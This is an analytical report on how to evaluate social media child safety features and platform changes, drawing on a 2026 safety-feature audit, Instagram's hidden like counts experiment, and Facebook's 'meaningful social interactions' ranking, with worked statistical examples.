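*Broken, Buried, or Missing*, by Matsumoto, Béjar and three colleagues, extended the work to TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as well as Instagram. The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of the same two universities, published it in June 2026. i24NEWS reported in *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* that testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative.

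Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 35 of 86 features passed and 51 failed. A feature passed only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it. Nine of the failures were "missing", meaning the testers couldn't trigger them even by following the company's description. Another 34 were "broken", meaning they failed in a way that defeated their purpose or were trivially easy to get around, and 12 of those were also hard to find. The other eight worked but were "buried" in the settings.

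| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

The failure rates come from Duffy's CNN story, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, and the counts in the table are calculated from those rates. Northeastern University's graphic shows 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, which would make the total 50 instead of 51.

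As Horváth (2026) points out in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, the table is a poor guide to which app is safest, and the researchers don't claim that it shows this. The companies chose how many features to advertise, so one could improve its pass rate by announcing ten trivial tools that worked but protected no one. The results by type of risk are more informative. Every tool meant to curb bullying failed on all four platforms, and only one in three tools against compulsive use passed. Instagram's default private accounts and TikTok's view-only version for children under 13, neither of which requires a child to do anything, both passed.

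The companies disputed much of this, and Duffy sets out their replies. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said some "missing" features had no reason to appear. For instance, the testers saw no warning screens over sensitive posts, but perhaps no sensitive posts had come up. Instagram also said its prompt to rethink a hurtful comment isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. If so, the testers may have been wrong to call the prompt missing, but it would still be absent among classmates who follow each other, where a parent might most expect it. In the 2025 tests, the prompt also failed to appear for an insult that Meta had used as an example when announcing it.

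Snap, which owns Snapchat, objected that the testers had deliberately bypassed protections, which typical users don't do. The objection is fair for a reminder to take a break, but less so for a barrier against predatory adults, who will try to get past it. The method was also simple, since an adult account could search for a teenager's username and send a friend request. According to The Star, New York Times reporters did the same nearly a month after the researchers had told the company about it.

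YouTube and Meta said that children can't dismiss time limits set by their parents. The researchers had excluded parental controls, so their results don't cover everything these companies offer families. YouTube added that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts said the tools gave them confidence. That figure doesn't measure how many parents use the tools or whether their confidence is justified. In the 2025 tests, Instagram's overview for parents didn't show that the app had recommended violent and self-harm material to the supervised account. An overview like that could leave a family worse off by falsely reassuring the parents.

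TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. But it had changed something, because the New York Times found in late June that the harmful search suggestions were gone. The reporter's teen account still filled with posts celebrating extreme thinness after a few searches about dieting.

### From a working feature to a benefit

Meta also told Duffy that Teen Accounts had reduced the sensitive material teenagers see, the unwanted approaches they get and their night-time use of Instagram. The failures the testers recorded don't refute this, because a filter that anyone can evade with a typo may still block most of what teenagers would otherwise have seen. Fairplay says its tests can't measure how often harm occurs. Checking Meta's claim would require data on real teenagers with and without the protections.

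Even if the claim is true, it is mostly about what teenagers were shown and how long they stayed, rather than how they felt. The same limit applies to YouTube's conspiracy videos. A viewer who stopped getting them as recommendations may have found something better, searched for them directly or moved to another site, and researchers can't tell which from a log of recommendations. Test accounts can't show how a change affects mood either, because they don't represent real users' feelings.

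A feature can also work as described and hardly ever be used. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) watched 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 look for safety settings on apps they used regularly. An expert needed four taps to set YouTube's screen-time reminder, while the teenagers who tried averaged 13. One searched several menus for "screen time" before learning that YouTube calls it "remind me to take a break". Setting every notification option on Instagram took the expert 83 taps, and most of the teenagers stopped long before that. One changed nothing and said, "I usually don't touch it." The averages are rough because there were so few participants, but the obstacles are plausible.

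Reporting tools show how few people a working feature may reach. Fairplay cites Meta's estimates that fewer than 1% of users who have a harmful experience report it, and that 2% of those who report it get help. By those estimates, fewer than 2 in 10,000 users who have a harmful experience report it and get help. Such figures rarely come out except through whistleblowers or lawsuits. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat increasingly rely on tools that people have to operate themselves. If so, these figures matter more.

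A feature's availability, use and effect are separate in this invented example. A company offers teenagers a bedtime reminder, and those who follow it sleep 15 minutes longer. The reminder works on 80% of teenagers' accounts because the rest have a false birth date or an old version of the app. The company can leave the reminder as an option in the settings or turn it on for everyone.

| | Optional | On by default |
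|---|---|---|
| Available: accounts on which it works | 80% | 80% |
| Used: share of those with it switched on | 6% | 90% |
| Used: share of those who heed it | 50% | 20% |
| Effect on those who heed it | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average effect across all teenagers | 0.4 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

The last row is the product of the four above it (0.80 × 0.06 × 0.50 × 15 ≈ 0.4). An audit with test accounts would pass both versions, because it checks only whether the reminder appears. The optional version might even score better, because fewer people dismiss it. But the default version adds six times as much sleep, assuming the reminder has no effect on people who ignore it.

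If any of the first three rows is zero, the result is zero, so a cheap audit should come before an expensive survey. Passing the audit is much less conclusive than failing it. If the SD of teenagers' nightly sleep is 60 minutes, the optional reminder's average effect is 0.006 SD, and a simple experiment would need more than 400,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The default version would need about 12,000 in each group, which a large platform could manage by withholding the reminder from some users at random.

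## Testing a change on some users first: hidden like counts on Instagram

Unlike outside testers, a company can choose which users get a change, so it can run a randomised experiment. Instagram tested hidden like counts this way in 2019, under the internal name Project Daisy. Most such tests stay private, but this one became public because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021. Harvard researchers later catalogued the documents in a discussion paper, *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*.

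### Splitting users into groups

*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook assigns people to tests. Software passes each account's ID through a hash, a function that scrambles it into an effectively random output. The output is always the same for a given account, so a user sees the same version on every visit.

The software also logs who reaches the part of the app that has changed. Few people are looking for work at any one time, so in a test of Facebook's job listings, averaging over everyone would make the effect hard to detect. Analysts therefore prefer to compare only the people who reached the feature. This is safe only if the change doesn't affect other users.

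### When friends are in different groups

Hidden like counts are hard to test on only some users because the benefit to one user can depend on which version her followers have. In the version Instagram tested, viewers couldn't see the like count on someone else's post, but the person who posted it still could. One participant expected to feel less embarrassed when a post got few likes, because "I'll be the only one that will notice". But if Instagram gives the change to a random 12% of users, including her, about 88% of her followers can still see her count.

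The usual remedy is to randomise whole clusters of people who interact with each other:

1. Analysts draw a network in which each account is a point and each line shows how much two accounts interact.
2. An algorithm searches for clusters with many lines inside them and few lines between them.
3. Chance assigns each cluster, as a unit, to the new version or the old one.

Some interactions always cross cluster boundaries. In a Facebook test that Karrer and colleagues describe, only about 40% of interactions were between people in the same cluster. If Instagram's clusters were similar and 12% of them got the change, about 47% of the interactions on a treated teenager's posts would come from people with hidden counts (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.12). That is far better than the 12% expected without clustering, but less than half of what she would get if Instagram hid counts for everyone.

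Spillover can hide an effect or inflate it, and Karrer and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, Facebook changed the reply box under Stories so that finding most emojis took an extra tap. Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. An ordinary test detected no change in the emoji replies creators received, because each creator heard from viewers in both groups. The clustered test showed a 6.4% fall in those replies. It also showed that 0.25% fewer people posted Stories each day, presumably because fewer of them were getting a response.

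The second test moved job listings with few applicants higher up the page. In the ordinary version, applications to jobs that nobody had yet applied for rose by 71.8%. When Facebook assigned whole commuting areas to the new or old ranking, instead of individual users, the rise was 49.7%. The ordinary test exaggerated the effect because users with the new ranking applied to these jobs first. If someone in the comparison group later applied for the same job, that application didn't count because the job already had an applicant, so the comparison group's count was lower than it would have been on its own.

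Clustering makes the results less precise. The margin of error in the jobs test grew from about 5 percentage points to 18, partly because the world has fewer than 20,000 commuting areas to randomise. Facebook's system therefore runs both kinds of test side by side by default, and a clear difference between their results is evidence of spillover. Karrer and colleagues expect that many product changes don't need clusters. For changes that do, clustering is still an established method, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), which credits LinkedIn with a refinement that increased its sample size fivefold.

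### Who answers the survey

Unlike a company's logs, which cover every user in a test, its surveys cover only the people who reply. If the change affects who replies, the survey results can be wrong even when the company assigned the groups perfectly.

Suppose a company invites 10,000 people in each group to rate their week from 1 to 5, and the change doesn't affect anyone's rating. Half of each group would answer 4 and the other half 3, so the true average is 3.5 in both. In the comparison group, 30% of each half reply, and the survey average is also 3.5. In the group with the change, 30% of the happier half still reply, but the new version irritates the less happy half, and only 20% of them reply. The survey now has 1,500 people answering 4 and 1,000 answering 3, for an average of 3.6. The company would report a gain of 0.1 points even though the change had no effect on the ratings people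 would give.

A gap in the number of replies, such as 3,000 in one group and 2,500 in the other, suggests that different kinds of people answered the survey in each group. Seven weeks into Project Daisy, 2,711 younger users with visible counts and 2,794 with hidden counts answered the survey, which is reassuring if Instagram invited equal numbers. The respondents could still differ even when the totals match, so an evaluator should also compare the two sets on something the company recorded before the test, such as their time on the app.

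Repeated surveys lose people too. In a later Instagram survey on social comparison, about 100,000 people answered the first wave and 15,000 returned for the second. Anyone using the second wave needs to know how the people who returned differed from those who dropped out.

### What Instagram wanted and what it tested

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in November 2019 that hiding like counts was "about young people," according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. He wanted to make the app feel less like a competition. The company also wanted to signal that it "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation, according to internal documents.

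Some earlier research supported hiding like counts. In Instagram's own studies, 37% of teenagers said that expecting too few likes or comments was a reason they gave up on posting something. A Facebook survey of 38,000 people in 18 countries, *Social Comparison and Facebook Feedback Positivity and Opportunities for Comparison*, found that people who compared themselves with others more often also saw more feedback on their friends' posts. The paper suggested hiding the counts. But those people also had more friends on Facebook and spent more time there, so the survey couldn't establish that the counts made them compare themselves more.

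The main experiment ran from 14 November to 25 December 2019, when Instagram hid like counts for 12% of its monthly users worldwide. The case study describes it as a network test, the company's term for a clustered experiment. Researchers surveyed users just before the experiment began, in its third week and in early January. Facebook tested its own version only in Australia, in October 2019 and January 2020.

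The people who answered Instagram's survey may not have been part of the clustered test. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* attributes the survey results to the network test, but elsewhere describes the survey as part of a "standard" A/B test. If the second description is right, most of the respondents' followers could still see their like counts, and the survey probably understates the effect of hiding like counts for everyone.

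### What changed and what didn't

The survey asked about the feed, likes and the change itself, on five-point scales. These are the averages for younger users in week 7:

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How meaningful was your time on Instagram? | 3.21 | 3.16 |
| How much did you care about the likes on your posts? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
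| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Only the last four differences were statistically significant. People cared less about likes and compared them less often, as Instagram had hoped. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some missed being able to. One participant said he might read a long meme only if it had a lot of likes.

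Older users' answers mostly moved in the same directions, but by less. In week 3, those with hidden counts felt slightly worse when looking at their feeds (3.34 against 3.41), and this difference was significant. By week 7 it had shrunk to 0.02 points. With 11 questions, two age groups and two dates, a change with no effect would produce about two significant results by chance, so this dip may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results on likes, because they appeared at both dates among younger users.

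Instagram also measured negative social comparison, or feeling worse about yourself because of other people's posts. Its researchers estimated a fall of 0.10 points on a five-point scale, plus or minus 0.08. Among teenage girls the estimate was 0.24, plus or minus 0.23, so the true effect on them could be anything from almost nothing to nearly half a point. If answers had a standard deviation of one point, that margin would imply only about 150 girls in each group. Statistically significant estimates from small groups also tend to be too large, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance.

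The case study and Euronews (2021) both give the overall fall as 2%, probably because 0.10 is 2% of five. Neither makes clear which test the figure comes from. The case study lists it under a January 2021 report that used surveys from the previous March and April, and the survey tables for the six-week test don't include a question on negative social comparison. Euronews attributes the effect to "opting in" to hide likes. If people chose to hide likes, the comparison wasn't random, and the 2% may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't. If Instagram assigned people to have likes hidden, the figure is sound but applies to a different product from the one Instagram eventually launched.

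In the company's logs, likes fell by 1.2% across all users in the test, comments by 2.1% and time on the app by 0.3%. Revenue fell by 1.0%, plus or minus 0.9, so the true loss could have been close to zero or close to 2%. On Facebook, the estimated revenue loss was 0.23%, plus or minus 2.29. The case study says that revenue there was "not significantly affected", which is correct but uninformative, since the test couldn't rule out a loss of 2.5%.

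### How small an effect the survey could detect

In 2020, Facebook employees showed Mark Zuckerberg a slide about the experiment that read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, quotes the slide. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how large a change had to be for the researchers to detect it.

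With n people in each group, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 × √(2/n) SD from zero. To have an 80% chance of such a result, the true effect must be another 0.84 × √(2/n) SD larger. Setting the effect d equal to the total, 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

The figure of 6,300 people per group for an effect of 0.05 SD comes from this formula (15.7 ÷ 0.0025). Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest effect that a test with n people per group can reliably detect, √(15.7 ÷ n). With 3,000 people per group, that is about 0.07 SD, so a test of this size would usually miss the effects of under 0.05 SD that are typical of ranking changes.

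People in the same cluster tend to resemble each other, so each additional person from a cluster adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between clusters. With 11 respondents per cluster and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.5, and the 6,300 becomes about 9,400. If nearly every respondent comes from a different cluster, as can happen when a small survey draws on a huge network, clustering adds almost nothing to the required sample.

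Baseline data, by contrast, reduce the required sample. If researchers asked the same people the same question before the test, they can subtract the part of each answer that the earlier one predicts. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two answers. With an r of 0.6, the original 6,300 becomes about 4,000. Karrer and colleagues found that adjusting for earlier behaviour could cut the error in their commuting-area tests by more than 30%, which has about the same effect as doubling the sample. Instagram's survey before the test could have provided such a baseline.

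The sample behind the well-being slide also needs checking, because the documents don't make clear which respondents it included. Each age group had nearly 3,000 respondents per condition. The smallest effect the test could detect would be about 0.08 standard deviations if the slide covers younger users alone, 0.05 if it covers both age groups (about 5,700 people per condition), and 0.32 if it covers only 150 teenage girls per condition.

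If the slide refers to the question about how people felt when looking at their feeds, the data are more informative than the sample-size formula suggests. The difference among younger users in week 7 was −0.01 points. Assuming an SD of one point and ignoring clustering, the confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.04 SD. Any improvement was therefore probably very small, at least while many friends could still see the counts. But feeling good about a feed isn't the same as overall well-being. In its Australian test, Facebook came closer to measuring overall well-being by asking people how good they had felt in the past seven days, and those averages also barely differed between groups. The columns for hidden and visible counts seem to be swapped in that test's published tables, which as printed contradict the accompanying text on whether hiding counts made popular posts harder to spot.

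### Success, failure or public relations

Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended launching the change, but called the decision "a judgment call". They cited enthusiasm from policymakers, the press and academics. The launch was planned to start on 3 March 2020. A later internal document instead set out the options of launching after more research and adjustments, or blocking the launch because the change had missed commercial targets, including revenue. The launch came in May 2021, 14 months late, and like counts stayed visible unless users chose to hide them.

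People have since described the same project as a success, a failure and a public-relations exercise:

- Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* lists the option to hide likes among the protections it developed from research and expert feedback. The Harvard case study goes further and credits the project with positive effects on teenagers' well-being.
- Wells and colleagues report that it "didn't improve life for teens". Mosseri told reporters in 2021 that it had changed how people felt much less than Instagram expected, and that users were divided over it.
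- Wells and colleagues also report that executives argued for a launch because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

The cases for success and failure rely mostly on different evidence. The case for success uses how much people cared about likes, how often they compared them, and whether they thought hiding counts would make Instagram better for them. That last question measures approval of the idea rather than well-being. The case for failure uses the well-being results, which showed little or no change. Both sets of results can be true, since someone may worry a little less about likes without feeling noticeably better overall.

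The executives' own words give good support to the public-relations explanation for the launch. But a company can do something useful in order to look good, so the motive doesn't show whether the change helped users. It is less clear how the revenue loss affected the decision. The documents show that the company considered blocking the launch on commercial grounds, but they also show weak benefits and mixed feedback, which could have led to the same delay.

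The Harvard researchers criticise the opt-in launch for giving up benefits that teenagers in the test had reported. This criticism seems fair for the narrow benefits, but hiding like counts by default would also have imposed the change on people who disliked it. Facebook said it offered a choice because users were divided.

### How an opt-in launch dilutes the result

The experiment hid counts for everyone in one group. After the launch, users had to find one setting to hide counts on other people's posts and another for their own posts. The tested effect therefore doesn't apply to Instagram as a whole, even if the test measured it perfectly.

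Take the fall of 0.10 points in negative social comparison and assume an SD of one point. Suppose that only people who turn on the setting benefit, and that they benefit as much as people in the test did. The uptake figures below are invented:

| Users who hide counts | Average fall across all users | People needed in each group to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the test | 0.10 points | 1,600 |
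| 20% | 0.02 points | 39,000 |
| 5% | 0.005 points | 630,000 |

If only 5% of users opt in, even a very large survey would probably fail to detect the benefit. The people who opt in may be those with the most to gain, which would raise the average benefit somewhat. But when a teenager hides like counts on other people's posts, her followers can still see the counts on hers. She can hide those separately, though hiding them on a single post might look like an admission that it did badly.

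Low uptake is a realistic assumption. At a trial in August 2026, states suing Meta presented internal documents that they said showed only a small share of teenagers had adopted its safety tools, according to MLex (2026). Mosseri testified that few teenagers knew of one safety feature, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*. The opt-in may not last for teenagers. Meta settled with the states that month, and Baller Alert's *Meta Settlement Ends Teen-Like Counts And Beauty Filters* says the agreement covers like counts.

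Since people who hide their counts probably differ from those who don't, an evaluator would do better to show a prompt about the setting to randomly chosen users. If the prompt raised uptake from 5% to 25% and lowered the average comparison score by 0.02 points, the average reduction among people who hid their counts because of the prompt would be 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.10 points. This assumes the prompt has no effect on anyone who ignores it.

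### When a year-long test reverses a short one

Project Daisy's surveys covered seven weeks, which may have been too short to catch slow effects like those in Facebook's experiment with notifications. "Notifications: why less is more", a post by members of the company's analytics team that the blog *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes, describes that experiment. Facebook sent some users only the few notifications they would probably rate most highly in a survey. Satisfaction improved but people used Facebook less, so by the usual standards the change looked like a trade-off between users and the company.

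The team kept the experiment running for a year. Use of Facebook gradually recovered and ended up higher than among people who received the normal number of notifications. If the team had decided after the first few weeks, it would have rejected a change that eventually improved both satisfaction and use. The likely explanation is that people respond to notifications at first but learn to ignore them, while people who get fewer slowly start opening the app on their own. The quoted account doesn't say how large these effects were. The improvement in satisfaction is better evidence of a benefit to users than the increase in use.

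Instagram later sent substantially fewer notifications without reducing engagement. It used a model, described in Meta (2022), that estimates how much each notification changes a person's behaviour, rather than how likely the person is to click on it. Someone who opens Instagram every morning may click on a notification at breakfast, but would have opened the app anyway, so the team targeted notifications that changed what people did.

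Click rates are a poor way to judge this kind of change. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that making notifications less repetitive led to fewer of them each day and a higher click rate. Some of that increase comes simply from sending fewer notifications. If a user clicks on 2 of 10 daily notifications and Instagram drops 5 that she always ignored, her click rate doubles from 20% to 40% even if she doesn't notice the difference. She may well prefer getting fewer notifications, but the company would have to ask her to find out.

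A holdout group can catch slow effects like these after a launch, but the comparison becomes harder to interpret over time. The friends of people in the holdout group have the new version, so spillover can make the two groups look more alike than they should. If the old version also drives away its unhappiest users during the year, those who remain may report better moods than users on the new version, which would make the old version look better even though it is worse. The company should survey people from both groups who have stopped using the app, or at least report how many left each group.

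## Judging a change after full launch: Facebook's feed ranking since 2018

Once Facebook had moved all its users to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking in early 2018, outsiders could no longer compare people who had the change with people who didn't. They have had to rely on the internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed and on before-and-after studies that use other websites or other kinds of post for comparison. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim of the change was to strengthen people's bonds and improve their well-being, but almost none of the evidence measures either outcome.

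### Does passive use harm people?

The case for the change rested on Ginsberg and Burke's earlier distinction between active use, such as messaging and commenting, and passive scrolling. Some of their best evidence for the benefits of active use came from a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University. People who sent or received more messages, comments and Timeline posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger when they talked with close friends, and posting status updates alone wasn't enough to produce them.

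Another of their examples fits poorly with the distinction between active and passive use. In an experiment at Cornell, stressed students got more of a boost from scrolling through their own Facebook profiles for five minutes than from looking at a stranger's, although both activities are passive.

Later research has given little support to the distinction between active and passive use. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, 2022) collected 172 associations from 40 survey-based studies. It counted an association as support only if it pointed in the expected direction and was not very small, which for one-off surveys meant a correlation of at least 0.10.

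| Hypothesis | Support from measures of well-being, such as happiness | Support from measures of ill-being, such as depression |
|---|---|---|
| Active use helps | 22 of 56 | 0 of 36 |
| Passive use harms | 7 of 46 | 15 of 34 |

That makes 44 out of 172, or about a quarter. Part of the problem is measurement, since 36 of the 40 studies defined active or passive use in their own way. The definitions that classified likes and comments were evenly split between calling them active and calling them passive. The distinction itself is also unclear. Messaging a friend is supposed to help because the friend writes back, but reading the reply is passive use.

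A larger review, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing*, covers 141 studies and about 145,000 people. Most of the links between social media use and mental health or well-being were negligible. Active use correlated with greater well-being (0.15), but also with more symptoms of anxiety (0.12).

Some evidence still favours the original idea. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* cites a study in which heavier browsing predicted more depressive symptoms six months later. *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation* (Godard, 2025) reports a week-long diary study in which young adults felt more connected after active use and less connected after passive use. Feeling connected predicted a better mood, although people varied a great deal.

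There is fair evidence that talking with close friends is good for many people, but much less that commenting in general is better than reading.

### Thirty points for a comment

Two news investigations of Haugen's documents describe how Facebook turned the idea into a score. They are Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, for the Wall Street Journal, and Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, for CNN. These were the points at launch:

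| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 30 for an RSVP according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant roughly that the text had at least five different words, though a message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends if friends' interactions counted in full.

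Facebook had just over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who gave the feedback mattered more than its type. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell, of the research nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the documents didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

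Facebook also used earlier experiments, in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write because of the extra feedback. This is a sensible way to find out what keeps people posting, but it doesn't show what makes them feel better.

Keeping people posting was a pressing concern for Facebook. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the number of original posts had been falling for years. Hagey and Horwitz report that employees feared users might eventually leave altogether. Zuckerberg publicly presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that time spent and some measures of engagement would fall, but one internal goal was to increase comments and original posts.

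The two motives are compatible. An employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them, and that could well be true. But an evaluator should know about the second motive, because a company that wants more comments may count more comments as success.

### What Facebook's own measurements found

The two investigations give these results for the change:

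| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent | Fell, according to Hagey and Horwitz; time looking at the News Feed rose, according to Metz |
| Comments | Kept falling, but more slowly, according to Hagey and Horwitz; social interactions rose, according to Metz |
| Daily users | Mostly improved, but Android use in India suffered |
| Revenue | Rose |
| Feed quality, in user surveys | Many users said it had got worse |
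| Trust in what close connections shared | Higher than for material from distant acquaintances |
| Political parties' posts | Parties in several countries said the change favoured negative posts |
| Well-being | Neither investigation reports a result |

The accounts of time spent are hard to reconcile. Hagey and Horwitz draw on tests from August 2018, while Metz draws on a November 2019 note covering all of 2018. Total time on Facebook could have fallen while time in the News Feed rose, or the effect could have changed during the year. It is therefore unclear whether the change reduced time spent, as Zuckerberg had said it would.

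The results for comments are easier to reconcile. Suppose comments would have fallen by 10% without the change and fell by 4% with it. Facebook's charts would still show a decline, but a randomised test would show about 7% more comments in the group with the new ranking (96 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.07).

User surveys from the summer of 2018 come closest to showing what users thought of the ranking change. Responses had become more negative, but this is weak evidence about the change itself. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the survey questions or the size of the drop, or mention a comparison group. The Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which broke that March, may also have lowered people's opinion of Facebook generally.

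The result on trust is more favourable to the company, but it compares two kinds of post. Users would benefit only to the extent that the new ranking replaced one kind with the other. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the benefits were smaller than the harm from rewarding reshares and comments.

Much of the evidence of harm concerns the people who write posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it,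 while animal stories and self-care articles got little attention.

Parties and publishers have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices, but Facebook's analysts did find a pattern that would reward those choices. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the analysts found the same pattern when they checked 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, since shocking news may attract both clicks and angry comments, but a publisher watching its own numbers would probably conclude that provoking angry comments brings more clicks.

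### Downstream MSI and the fixes

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which contained an unusual amount of misinformation and abuse. They focused on a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher in a user's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further after that user reshared it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A user has a 10% chance of writing a significant comment on a friend's photo, which gives the photo 3 points (0.10 × 30). She has a 3% chance of writing one on a political rumour and a 2% chance of resharing it without text, which gives the rumour 1 point (0.03 × 30 + 0.02 × 5). If Facebook counts only her own likely interactions, the photo ranks higher. If it also counts the argument that her reshare would set off among her friends and their friends, and that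 argument is worth 300 points, her 2% chance of resharing adds 6 points (0.02 × 300). The rumour then ranks higher, with 7 points to the photo's 3, even though she is more interested in the photo.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed showing people fewer "deep reshares", meaning posts by someone they neither followed nor had as a friend. In early tests, weakening downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

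That condition made the fix very hard to approve. The argument for weakening downstream MSI was that some of the interactions it produced were bad for people, but removing them would lower the total. Facebook needed a separate measure of whether users were better off to decide whether the loss was worth it.

Facebook did adjust the score in other ways. By 2020 it had cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and that autumn it planned to cut the reaction to zero and stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Metz quotes a planning document in which employees asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts.

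Facebook has replied to accusations other than the claim that the change made feeds worse. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely right but does not rebut that claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any system of this kind and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. She also said that the company had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch.

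### Why those tests could miss the angrier posts

Testing a change on only some users holds almost everything else on the service constant, including what other people post. That is normally useful, but here it hides one of the main effects of the ranking change, which is how it alters what people post.

A hypothetical party's policy posts and attack posts each get 10,000 views. A new ranking halves the audience for policy posts and triples the audience for attack posts. If Facebook tests the ranking on 1% of users, a policy post gets 9,950 views and an attack post gets 10,200, a difference the party won't notice. When everyone gets the new ranking, the numbers are 5,000 and 30,000, and the party's social media team soon learns to write more attack posts.

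Keeping a holdout group on the old ranking solves only part of the problem, because its members read posts by the same parties and publishers as everyone else. In this second invented example, the table gives the share of hostile posts in the average feed:

| | Old ranking | New ranking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test before launch | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Holdout comparison a year after launch | 16% | 20% | 4 points |

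The true effect of the launch is an increase of 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20%. The early test measures 2 of those points and the year-long holdout measures 4. Both comparisons are done correctly, but they leave out the effect of posts becoming more hostile for both groups.

Assigning clusters of friends to the new or old version, as Facebook does for other spillovers, doesn't help much either, because a national newspaper or party writes for all the clusters at once. An evaluator needs groups large enough to have their own writers, such as whole countries, or a comparison with something outside Facebook.

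### Difference-in-differences

A simple before-and-after comparison is easy to get wrong. Hagey and Horwitz cite a finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. That period started before the ranking change, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so Spaniards may have been angrier everywhere, not just on Facebook.

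Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group that didn't get the new ranking. Suppose researchers ask people to rate their mood from 0 to 10, in January before a launch and in May after it:

| | January | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Users of another service | 6.2 | 6.6 | +0.4 |

Facebook could truthfully announce that its users' mood had improved by 0.3 points. But the comparison group improved by 0.4, so the estimated effect of the launch is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 points. The groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the launch, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

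Researchers can't check that assumption directly, because they can't see what would have happened without the launch. They can check whether the two groups' figures moved together in earlier months, and can run the calculation on a false launch date, which should give an effect near zero. They also need to check that nothing else affected only one group around the time of the launch, and that the launch didn't affect the comparison group. If Facebook's unhappiest users moved to the other service in March, for example, the May figures for both groups would be misleading.

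### News sites and local parties

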